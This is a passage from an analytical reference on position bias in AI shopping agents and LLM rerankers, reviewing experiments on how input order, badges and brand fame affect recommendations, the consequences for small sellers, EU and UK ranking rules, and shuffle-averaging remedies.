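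### Eight products on a mock shop page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and let AI models buy from it. Each page showed eight products of one kind, in two rows of four. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The model received a screenshot and an instruction to choose one product that would suit a typical person. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning.

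The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category, randomly changing the order of the eight products and their details, including prices, ratings and review counts. About two-thirds of the prices were between 0.74 and 1.35 times the original. In each version, one to four products had a "Sponsored" badge, one had an "Overall Pick" badge showing that the shop recommended it, and one had a low-stock notice.

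A famous brand was as likely to appear in the bottom row as in the top row, so position was not confounded with relevance or popularity.

To measure each influence separately, the researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of how buyers choose among several options. It gives product j a score

Uⱼ = position + badges + a·ln(price) + b·rating + c·ln(reviews) + θⱼ,

where θⱼ stands for everything else about the product, such as its brand and description. The chance that the model buys product j is then

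P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)).

The fit used between 3,756 and 3,953 choices per model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds by exp(1.224), or 3.4. The second column added another 0.557 compared with the fourth.

These estimates give the share of sales that each place would get if all eight products were equally attractive. Without any position effect, every share would be 12.5%.

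| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

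Claude Sonnet 4 buys a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. Moving the product to one of the two middle places in the top row raises that to 23% or 27%. Moving it to the top left corner, where a person would start reading, raises the rate only half as much. GPT-4.1 strongly favours the top left corner, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tends to choose products on the right. A shop would therefore need to know which model a customer was using to choose the best place for a product.

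### How much is the top row worth?

The same estimates can express a place on the page as a price. Suppose a seller's product moves from the bottom row to the top and the seller then multiplies its price by λ, just enough to cancel the gain. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and the price enters as −1.623 × ln(price). The two changes cancel when

1.224 − 1.623 × ln λ = 0, so λ = exp(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.1.

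The seller could roughly double the price and sell as often as before. Allouah and colleagues did this calculation for several features:

| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
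| "Sponsored" badge | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The last row means that a sponsored product needs a lower price to sell as often as an unsponsored one in the same position. Advertising can still be worthwhile if it buys a better position. If sponsorship moves a product from the bottom row to the top, the combined effect of sponsorship and the new position is worth about 96% of the price with Claude Sonnet 4 and 64% with GPT-4.1, but only 4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

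The doubling is an extrapolation, because only about 1% of the experiment's random price changes doubled a price or more.

The exchange rate also depends on the other listings on the page. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues showed the models eight listings that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Under the fitted choice model, Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the cheaper one about 13% of the time, hardly more than chance. It did so in 99.5% of the trials, and GPT-4.1 in about 91%. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of the trials, although that advantage is worth a third of the price in the table.

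On most real shop pages, the products differ in many ways and no single difference settles the choice. The top row makes up for a doubled price only on pages like these, and only on average.

### Does the effect survive in a plain list?

A model could favour the top row because of how it processes images, in which case the result would say little about rerankers that read text. Allouah and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a plain text list of the eight products and their details, in random order. This is close to the candidate list that a listwise reranker reads. Again assuming equally attractive products, the estimates imply these shares:

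| Place in the list | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 13% | 22% |
| 4 | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 9% |
| 6 | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| 7 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 8 | 4% | 9% | 11% |

Claude Sonnet 4 chooses products steadily less often the further down the list they appear, and it chooses the first more than seven times as often as the last. GPT-4.1 strongly favours the first position and treats the other seven much alike. Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to favour the third position, but it had only 100 runs per category instead of 500, and the differences between most of its other positions and the last could be due to chance.

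Claude Sonnet 4 skipped the top left corner of the page but favoured the first line of the list, so a model's preference in one format does not predict its preference in another. Badges also affected the models' choices more in the list than on the page. With GPT-4.1, a "Sponsored" badge cut a 10% chance of selection to 1.8% in the list and to 8% on the page. The loss in the list is larger than the gain from moving to first place, so a product labelled as sponsored at the top would have about half the odds of the same product at the bottom without the label.

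### Telling the model to ignore position

An obvious remedy is to ask the model to ignore a product's position. Allouah and colleagues added the sentence "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" to the instruction and told the model which details to consider. In a further version, they added that the user was price sensitive. The table shows how much the favoured place multiplied a product's odds of being chosen under each instruction. The page figures compare the top row with the bottom row, and the list figures compare the favoured place with the last.

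| Model and favoured place | Normal instruction | Ignore position | Ignore position, user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row of the page | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, top row of the page | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row of the page | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, first in the list | 7.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, first in the list | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
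| Gemini 2.5 Flash, third in the list | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Asking the models to ignore position removed only a small part of the advantage. The paper calls Claude Sonnet 4's change on the page statistically insignificant, but the drop is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. These chat models responded slightly better than the small film reranker that Zhang and colleagues tested with similar instructions, but the difference is too small to matter to a seller in the bottom row.

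Information about the user had a much larger effect. When it showed that price mattered, the models' choices became three to six times as sensitive to price. The monetary value of a top-row position fell from about 105% of the product's price to 11% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 97% to 7% for GPT-4.1. The "Overall Pick" badge lost nearly all its influence on both models. Vague requests, like weak product descriptions, lead to more close decisions, in which position matters more.

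Some of the position effect remained. With Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row nearly doubled a product's odds of being chosen, which matters most when two sellers charge almost the same price.

### The favoured place can change overnight

Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release while Allouah and colleagues were doing their study, so
they ran the same products through both versions, shuffling only the positions. In the preview version, being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 0.93, a slight bias towards the bottom row. In the official release, it multiplied them by 1.8. The researchers call this an inversion, but the earlier bias was so weak that the update mostly created a new one.

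The update also changed which products sold. One Fitbit watch's share of its category's sales fell by 25 percentage points, and one mouse pad's fell by 16.5. Positions were random in both runs, so these losses came from how the new model evaluated the products, not from where they appeared on the page.

Position bias can also change between model updates. The researchers ran the main experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved almost the same both times, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew from 1.4 to 1.9 in odds. An audit of a shopping tool can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

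### When offers arrive one at a time

A shopping agent may also negotiate with sellers, whose offers then reach it in some order. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a market at Microsoft, with invented customers and businesses. AI agents acting for the customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged them, received offers and paid for one. Other AI agents replied for the businesses.

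To test for position bias, the researchers gave the customer's agent a search list of three identical businesses and varied their order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the business listed third 57% of the time in the restaurant market and 67% in the contractor market.

The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Every model favoured the first offer, which won between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. Responding first didn't always give businesses the 10- to 30-fold advantage that the paper reports. When GPT-4.1 chose between contractors, the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

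GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested in both the simulated market and the mock shop, but they showed clear position effects only in the shop. The market listed three options rather than eight, and agents there could exchange messages with the businesses before buying. The order of those messages may have influenced their choices instead of the order of the search results.

First-offer bias can also have a simpler cause than position bias. The agent may pay as soon as it gets an acceptable offer and never read the later ones. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happened, because the agents did not seem to compare offers. If the offers were as alike as the businesses in the list test, customers lost nothing when their agents accepted the first one, but the slower businesses lost a sale. An experiment could distinguish stopping early from a preference for the first message by holding back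 all the offers and then showing them together in random order.

Customers can also lose when the businesses differ. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists include more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive early and be chosen, but they did not test this explanation separately.

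An agent may also stop reading early in an ordinary shop if it has to open a page to see a product's details. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a simulated test of eight language models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The models were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and viewing a product's details carried an artificial cost. An agent that opened pages from the top and stopped after three would miss a bargain in tenth place, even if it had no position bias among the pages it read.

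### Does the tenth search result have no chance?

Jin, Zeng and colleagues make a stronger claim than any of these studies in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (February 2026, revised in October). They write that the order of the search results largely determines what an assistant recommends, even after the model has reranked them.

One study tested whether changing a product's text could promote it in AI rankings. It collected the top ten Amazon search results for 200 products in each of 15 categories, then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 to rank each list from most to least relevant. The product to be promoted was always the tenth result. In the baseline, with no changes to the text, that product reached the top five 0% of the time for every model in every category.

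Taken literally, a 0% success rate across 3,000 products and four models means that the tenth product never reached the top half in about 12,000 rankings. A model would almost have to copy Amazon's order to produce that. But the 0% may not be a measurement, because the researchers write in the setup section that they "use the original ranking as the baseline". If that means Amazon's ranking, the target is tenth by definition, and its success rate is 0% whatever the models do. The discussion of the results implies, however, that the baseline is the models' own ranking of the unchanged list, in which case the 0% is a real measurement.

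Even a real zero would not isolate position bias, because Amazon's search also ranked the tenth product as the weakest match of the ten.

Jin and colleagues also offer a formula for how a product's chances fall with its place k in the search results:

log P(product at place k ranks first) = f − λk + c.

Here f is how well the product's text fits the query, λ is the penalty for each step down the list, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The paper states this formula as an assumption. With a λ of 0.3, the paper puts the tenth product's chance below 0.05, calls this "approximately 0%" and says it explains the baseline.

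The formula does not give zero, however. If ten products fit the query equally well, each one's chance of ranking first is

P(k) = exp(−0.3k) / (exp(−0.3 × 1) + … + exp(−0.3 × 10)).

With a penalty of 0.3, the first product wins 27% of the time and the tenth 1.8%. Over 200 products, the tenth result would still win three or four times per category. The gap between the expected results and the zeros is wider for the top five. If the model fills the rest of its ranking by applying the same rule to the remaining products, the tenth product reaches the top five about 14% of the time. Either the real penalty is much steeper than 0.3, or the tenth products were much worse matches, or the zeros do not describe the models' behaviour. The appendix suggests checking the assumption with what is effectively a placement test.

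Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to such a test. The researchers took the top three products for each search in the home and kitchen category, added a different type of promotional text to each, and tried all six orders. Each type of text appeared equally often in each position, so its effect averages out. On average, the product listed first was the top recommendation 46% to 48% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 27% to 28% for the second and 24% to 26% for the third. If position had no effect, each figure would be 33%.

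Products listed first had a clear advantage, but those listed last still had a reasonable chance of being ranked top. Content could also outweigh position, since a product with the least effective type of text was ranked top in only 2.5% to 5% of cases even when it was listed first. The paper does not make clear whether the products moved along with the texts. If only the texts moved, the first place always held Amazon's best match, and part of its advantage came from relevance.

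### Real catalogues and newer models

These experiments differ in how closely they resemble real shopping. The mock shop used real listings on an artificial page, the simulated market used invented businesses, and Jin and colleagues used real Amazon results but supplied them to the models directly. A live assistant's candidate list is hidden, so outsiders can seldom reorder it. Tests on live catalogues therefore tend to show what an assistant chose but not how much the order affected the choice.

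*3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, November 2026) reports 1,980 picks by three Claude models from the same 20 products sold through Shopify, a platform for online shops. Each model had a different favourite product. On the mock shop page, models favoured different positions as well as different products, and either difference could produce this result. Manic's numbers are evidence about position only if the order of the 20 products varied at random between runs.

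A test by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz suggests more agreement between shopping agents. According to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds*, an agent chose the same product as at least one other agent 73% of the time. More specific requests changed some of the choices. The test didn't shuffle the search results, so the overlap could reflect the products' quality, fame or position in the list.

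Shopping agents built on newer models are still unreliable in other respects. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs, and they bought an obviously fake deal in more than a third of them. Claude Opus was the only model that never did. Such large differences between models are a reason not to apply the 2025 position results to a 2026 agent without repeating the shuffle. A single figure for "AI shoppers" is also of little use to a seller, because customers may arrive through several different models.

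## What does this mean for small sellers and independent creators?

Small sellers and independent creators may lose exposure when an AI system chooses what to recommend, but the evidence does not show that an item's position in the input is the main cause. In tests on eight public datasets, retrievers left out at least 81% of the items that users later chose, so no reranker could have recommended them. Comparisons with ordinary search are mixed, and Google's AI answers cite popular websites less often than its ordinary results do.

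The full argument that position bias harms small sellers makes four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Retrievers place small sellers lower | Studies of brand fame, none of seller size | Plausible, but not measured directly |
| A lower input position costs exposure | Shuffle and placement tests | Strong for some models, reversed for others |
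| The loss grows as clicks and sales feed later rankings | Experiments in online shops used by people | Good for human shoppers, untested for AI agents |
| AI tools leave small sellers worse off than ordinary search did | Comparisons of the websites that each one cites | Mixed |

### Do retrievers place small sellers lower?

Jin and colleagues assume that small sellers' products rank lower in search results, but their study of Amazon results did not record seller size. A direct test would compare each product's place in a shop's search results with its seller's revenue, sales or age, among products of similar quality. The closest studies measured brand fame instead, which is a rough substitute for size because a small workshop can be well known in its niche and a large manufacturer can sell under a name few people recognise.

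There are good reasons to expect small sellers and independent creators to be at a disadvantage. A retriever that learns from purchases has no purchase data for a new product. Shops also publish figures that grow with the size of a business. For example, Amazon's page of competing offers shows each seller's lifetime number of ratings. *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024) argues that this number favours sellers with many products in many categories and may steer customers away from small specialists.

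The most detailed figures on fame come from Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*. They work for a company called Unusual, and the paper doubles as marketing advice. They collected about 37,000 answers to commercial questions, mostly from GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, and looked for 533 brands in five levels of prominence. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting:

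| Level | Examples | Appeared in the search | Recommended, if it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce, HubSpot | 77% | 40% |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive, Trello | 60% | 47% |
| Mid-market brands | Copper, Sentry | 23% | 35% |
| Specialists | Logz.io, Wrike | 8% | 25% |
| Regional brands | Pennylane, BrightPay | 3% | 13% |

Category leaders were roughly 25 times as likely as regional brands to appear in the search, but only three times as likely to be recommended once they appeared. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap in recommendation rates among brands that appeared nearly vanished (25% against 23% at the high setting). Most of the difference therefore arises during retrieval. About half of the specialist and regional brands did not appear in any run.

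The table probably overstates the disadvantage of regional brands. Jack and colleagues counted a question as relevant if it belonged to the brand's sector, so a payroll program sold in one country could count as missing from an answer to a buyer in another. Whether a brand appeared also depended on the search tool. Of the specialist brands that appeared at all, 60% did so only when the researchers replaced the AI companies' own web search with an outside service, Exa or Brave, compared with 14% of the category leaders that appeared.

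A language model can also favor well-known brands before it reads any results, because it writes the search queries, and a query that names a brand will return pages about that brand. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) put 80 shopping questions about the Italian market to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity Sonar, and measured each brand's popularity by how often people in Italy search for it on Google. Among the travel brands GPT-5.5 mentioned in its answers, its first search had already named 45% of those in the most popular fifth, but only 7% of those in the least popular fifth. For insurance, the shares were 8% and 1%.

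### How much is lost before the reranker starts?

*The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026) measured how often a retriever's top 100 items included the one a user later chose. Across eight product, film and news datasets, the share ranged from 2% to 19%. The table shows the best result for four of the datasets, next to the share expected from 100 random picks.

| Dataset | Items in the catalogue | Best retriever | 100 random picks |
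|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 1,416 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Amazon Electronics | 28,981 | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Movies | 53,709 | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| MovieLens | 19,886 | 18.9% | 0.5% |

The retrievers did much better than chance on the large catalogues but still missed nearly all users' items. The language models in Wang's tests received only the first 30 candidates because the prompt had no room for more. On Amazon Beauty with a standard retriever, cutting the list from 100 candidates to 30 reduced the share of users whose item was on it from 8.2% to 3.2%.

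Many tests of rerankers hide this loss by adding the right item to the candidate list. Zhang and colleagues did this because their retriever's top 100 held only about 1% of the relevant items on the sparse Amazon data. The method is sensible for studying position bias, but the results show little about how often a product reaches customers. When Wang stopped adding the right item, a small reranker's nDCG@10 fell by 92 to 95%.

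Suppose a camera would suit 1,000 shoppers and the retriever retrieves it for 48 of them. An order-invariant reranker could change the outcome for at most those 48. A retriever that found the camera twice as often would pass it to the reranker for another 48 shoppers.

Shoppers feel less of this loss than the percentages suggest, because the tests count only one item as correct for each user and the list may contain others they would have liked. But the seller of the missing item gains nothing when a shopper finds a good substitute from a competitor. The figures are not broken down by seller, so they cannot show whether small sellers bear more than their share of the loss. Wang also does not extend the result to shops' own systems, which have more data than public datasets provide.

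Retrieval can also concentrate attention on a few items. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii, 2026) tested a film recommender on 500 users it had almost no information about. The retriever's top 200, from a catalogue of 49,157 films, contained 10.9% of the relevant ones. After reranking, only three different films came first, and one of them came first for 49% of the users.

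Position bias cannot explain that result, because this small reranker scores films one at a time. Most of the concentration was already in the retriever's lists, which had only four different films in first place. With so little information about each user, the system had little basis for recommending different films to different people.

### An unfamiliar name

Appearing late in the candidate list hurts a product with some models and helps it with others. A little-known seller can also be at a disadvantage in any order, because the model does not recognise the name. Monaco and colleagues tested this by giving four models five product pages and replacing the brand and product names on one page with invented ones, leaving every other word the same. Each page appeared equally often in each position, so input order could not affect the comparison. Over 24 questions, the page had an average rank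 of 3.21 with its real names and 3.65 with the invented ones, which is 0.44 places worse.

Being less popular was not enough to cause this loss. When the researchers put another real brand's name on the page, the new brand ranked about equally well whether it was better or less known than the original. A less-known real brand still ranked 0.19 places higher than an invented one. The result is worse news for a company founded after the model's training ended than for a small company that has been around for years. However, AI search engines had already mentioned even the less-known brands in this test, so it does not cover the most obscure sellers.

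*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that known brands won almost every time against otherwise identical products, but lost this advantage once there was any difference in quality. The products' characteristics then explained 82% of the variation in the models' choices. Position also matters most when a decision is close, so both effects can hurt a new seller whose phone cover is much like the others, but a seller with a visibly better cover may escape them.

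### How an early lead can grow

Recommendations produce clicks and sales, and retrievers learn from those. Suppose a list shows two equally good cameras, and every shopper notices the first but only half notice the second. If one in ten shoppers who notice a camera clicks on it, the first gets 10 clicks per 100 shoppers and the second gets 5.

In a hypothetical example, shoppers like two cameras, A and B, equally, but A happens to be ranked first in the first month. All 1,000 shoppers notice A and only 500 notice B. One in ten of those who notice a camera click on it, so A gets 100 clicks and B gets 50. A retriever trained on these clicks gives A the higher score, which keeps it in first place the next month. After six months A has 600 clicks and B has 300, which makes the ranking look correct even though the ranking caused the difference.

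One correction is to divide each camera's clicks by the share of shoppers who noticed its place. That gives 100/1 for A and 50/0.5 for B, so both cameras score 100. This is difficult in practice because a shop has to estimate how many shoppers notice each place.

Dzhoha, Kurennoy and colleagues, in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, corrected for position in another way at Zalando, a large online fashion shop. During training, they included the position where each product had appeared as an input to the ranking model, so that it could learn the effect of position separately from the product's appeal. When the model ranked products for customers, they set this input to the same default position for every product.

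In a live test that Zalando ran for several weeks in 2024, the average popularity of the top six products fell by 5.7%, and the share of the catalogue that accounts for 10% of all interactions grew by 3.1%. Attention spread more evenly, with no significant change in customer engagement or financial results. However, the catalogue measure covers only the most popular products, so it doesn't show how much of the gain reached the least-known brands. The study also concerned human shoppers, not language models.

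According to VoxEU, researchers tested whether sales lead to more sales on the online marketplace AliExpress by placing orders at random with small exporters and following them for four months. The orders led to a small but statistically significant rise in the exporters' later sales. *Search and Information Frictions on Global E-Commerce Platforms* adds that the large number of exporters on the site undermines this effect, making it harder for a good new seller to grow through early orders alone.

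When an AI agent does the buying, its position bias replaces the human shopper's, and the loop could run in either direction. Suppose a shop sells eight equally good products and sorts them each month by the previous month's sales. In the text-list test by Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's preferences implied that the first place would get about 30% of sales and the last about 4%. With 1,000 sales a month, the order would hardly change, and after a year the first product would have sold about 3,600 units and the last about 480.

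Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to favour third place in the same test. The product there would sell best and move up to first place, where it would sell less. Another product would then take third place, so the order would keep changing and sales would spread more evenly over the year. Both cases are only arithmetic based on one 2025 experiment. Testing them would require letting agents buy from a shop for several months while its retriever learned from their purchases.

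### Are small sellers worse off than with ordinary search?

Ordinary search also favours whatever comes first. A researcher could test whether AI tools are worse for small sellers by putting the same shopping questions to AI tools and ordinary search engines and counting how often small sellers appear in each. Existing comparisons mostly count websites rather than sellers.

AI search can use little-known sites more than ordinary search does. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI search systems. On average, 53% of the websites used by AI Overviews, Google's summaries above its search results, were outside the ordinary top 10, and 27% were outside the top 100. Sites outside the million most visited made up 11% of the ordinary results, 15% of the sources in AI Overviews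 and 19% of those used by GPT-4o with a search tool.

A larger share of links does not always bring small sites more visitors. GPT-4o with a search tool used less than one web page per query on average, compared with about ten in ordinary search, so small sites got a larger share of far fewer links.

A larger comparison from December 2025, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It sent 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ordinary search was significantly more likely to return popular websites, while the two AI systems returned more content owned by Google. For short product searches, only 8% of all the sources returned by ordinary search or AI Overviews appeared in both. A shop's ranking in ordinary search is therefore a poor guide to whether AI Overviews will cite it. But AI Overviews appeared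 for only 17% of these product searches, so ordinary results still determined what shoppers saw in most of them.

Counting websites can mislead, because an obscure review site may recommend a famous brand. Monaco and colleagues found that in 36% of the brand mentions they checked, the brand's name appeared only on other companies' pages. When they counted brands instead of websites, the most popular fifth received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions as the average brand, depending on the AI system. Web search did not reduce this advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without web search and 0.89 more with it.

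These figures exclude brands that the AI systems rarely or never mentioned, so the real gap between famous and obscure brands is probably wider. Monaco and colleagues did not test the same questions on ordinary Google search, which might favour popular brands at least as much.

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found much less favouritism towards famous brands. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for brands in five product categories, with web search switched off. In 1,200 lists, the models never recommended L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer for hiking jackets, or Black+Decker for cordless drills. In every category except cruises, how readily consumers think of a brand had little to do with how prominently the models recommended it. In the mock shop, too, some brands never made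 a sale, including Amazon Basics in the stapler test, so having a large company behind a product does not guarantee a recommendation.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they define popularity differently. Monaco and colleagues measured it by Google searches. Malthouse and colleagues found that search interest was the best predictor of recommendations, ahead of advertising and news coverage. Both results suggest that AI models favour brands that people look up online. A small company with an enthusiastic following may do better on search interest than on sales, but neither study tested such companies separately.

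AI tools can also give shoppers access to more sellers. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) notes that Amazon's Shop Direct lists over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants outside Amazon's own marketplace. In the paper's mathematical model of a platform and three firms, the firm outside the platform goes from no sales to a profit once an AI tool can recommend its product. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that shoppers cannot find the outside firm without AI, and that AI recommends products based on their true value to each shopper, without position bias.

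### Musicians, writers and small publishers

None of the shuffle and placement tests described earlier used music, and none compared artists by audience size. The nearest evidence concerns a different use of language models. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) reports that when a language model helped to build the user profiles behind recommendations on streaming data, each person's list became about 4% more varied than with a simple baseline, but the recommendations to all users together covered about 80% less of the catalogue. If the same happened on a music service, individual listeners might notice nothing wrong while far fewer musicians reached an audience.

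Position bias has been tested on books, but no test compares bestselling authors with unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues found that order mattered more for Amazon books than for films, so books are a likely place to find harm. The closest thing to a test of obscure works is a study of films by Bito and colleagues, which found that reversing a list changed the ranking about as much for unpopular films as for popular ones. But each list contained films of similar popularity. In a real recommender, an unknown film competes with hits, and the retriever will often have put the hits first.

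The evidence for small publishers is more direct, though it concerns which pages an AI system cites, not the order in which it reads them. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were significantly less likely to cite websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though AI Overviews can still use their content. A publisher that blocks the crawler to protect its work may therefore lose visibility. The comparison was observational, however, and sites that block the crawler may differ from others in ways that also affect citation.

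A citation in an AI Overview is also less dependable than a place in ordinary search results. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated the same queries two months apart, only 18% of the web pages in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% in ordinary search. For a small publisher that relies on advertising, the resulting swings in traffic could matter as much as the average number of visitors.

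### What can sellers do?

Rewriting a product's description sometimes increases its sales. In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues gave an AI agent sales data on the competition and had it revise one product's description. The product's share of sales rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model did the buying. That is a large gain in a market of eight products, where the average share is 12.5%. But only a quarter of the experiments showed a statistically significant increase, so most sellers who tried this once would see no clear benefit.

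Changing only the style of a product page seems to have almost no effect on its rank. Monaco and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite product pages in three ways, such as putting the decisive information first or using a more authoritative tone, and a second model checked that no facts had changed. The rewrites improved a page's rank by 0.02 places on average, and the margin of error rules out an average gain above 0.05. The agent in the mock shop may have done better because it had more freedom to choose what to emphasise, but the two studies also used different products, models and measures.

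Concrete information about whom a product suits looks more promising than polished writing. Malthouse and colleagues found that Craftsman drills never appeared when the request was simply for a cordless drill. They appeared in 35% of the lists when requests described the buyer's needs and experience, and in 81% when requests used language from the brand's own marketing. The experiment changed the shopper's request, not the seller's text, but a seller can still prepare for such requests by stating plainly which jobs, budgets and users a product is for. Monaco and colleagues also found that more detailed requests reduced the advantage of popular brands, although only modestly.

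Some of these gains would cancel out if every seller did the same, because a shopper who buys one camera does not buy the others. But improvements in accuracy would still help customers.

Paid placement is risky for sellers with small budgets, because a "Sponsored" label can lower a product's chance of being recommended by more than the better position raises it. Sellers also usually cannot check what position their product received.

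### Ranking rules in the EU and the UK

European law on ranking deals mainly with disclosure. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation (Regulation 2019/1150) requires online marketplaces to state in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and to explain how payment can affect a seller's place. Its definition of ranking covers any technology, so these duties still apply when a marketplace ranks with a language model. But the regulation does not require platforms to reveal their algorithms, and it sets no limit on how much a ranking may depend on input order. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the EU regulation as part of a wider revision of digital law.

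Other rules address particular kinds of unfair ranking. EU consumer law bans undisclosed paid placement in search results. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars large platforms designated as gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the competition regulator set conduct rules for firms with strategic market status. The regulator gave Google that status in general search in October 2025, covering AI Overviews but not the Gemini assistant.

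These rules fit an AI system inside a marketplace better than a stand-alone assistant, whose provider may have no contract with the recommended sellers. They also do little to help a small seller prove position bias, because the seller would need the candidate lists or the results of a shuffle test that only the platform can run.

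## What makes rankings depend less on order, and at what cost?

The surest way to stop the input order from affecting a ranking is to score each candidate without letting the model see the others. A shop that controls the model can do this in a single call, but the method lowered ranking quality in tests on films, books and fashion. A shop that can only send prompts to a closed model has to pay for extra calls instead, and averaging the results of a few shuffled lists still leaves much of the instability. Asking the model to ignore position achieves little, so every remedy has to change the input, the scores or the model itself.

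### Averaging over shuffled lists

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the candidates several times, rank each version and combine the rankings. A Borda count combines them by assigning points. In a list of five cameras, first place earns four points, second place three, and so on down to none for last place. The assistant in the first part of this reference ranked the cameras B, A, D, C, E and then A, B, C, E, D. Suppose it ranks them a third time as B, D, A, E, C.

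| Camera | First run | Second run | Third run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The combined ranking is B, A, D, C, E. Camera D, which the human judges ranked second, is in the top three again, although it came last in the second run.

*Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested an influential early version, permutation self-consistency, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The method looks for the ranking that disagrees with the individual runs on the fewest pairs, instead of counting points. For the five cameras, this gives the same ranking as Borda. With 20 shuffled versions of BM25's top 20 passages, GPT-4's nDCG@10 rose from 60.9 to 64.9 out of 100 on one set of web searches and from 57.8 to 62.5 on another. GPT-3.5 gained only 0.5 and 2.0 points. Five shuffled versions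 gave about two-thirds of the improvement from 20. The calls can run at the same time, so the method adds cost but little delay.

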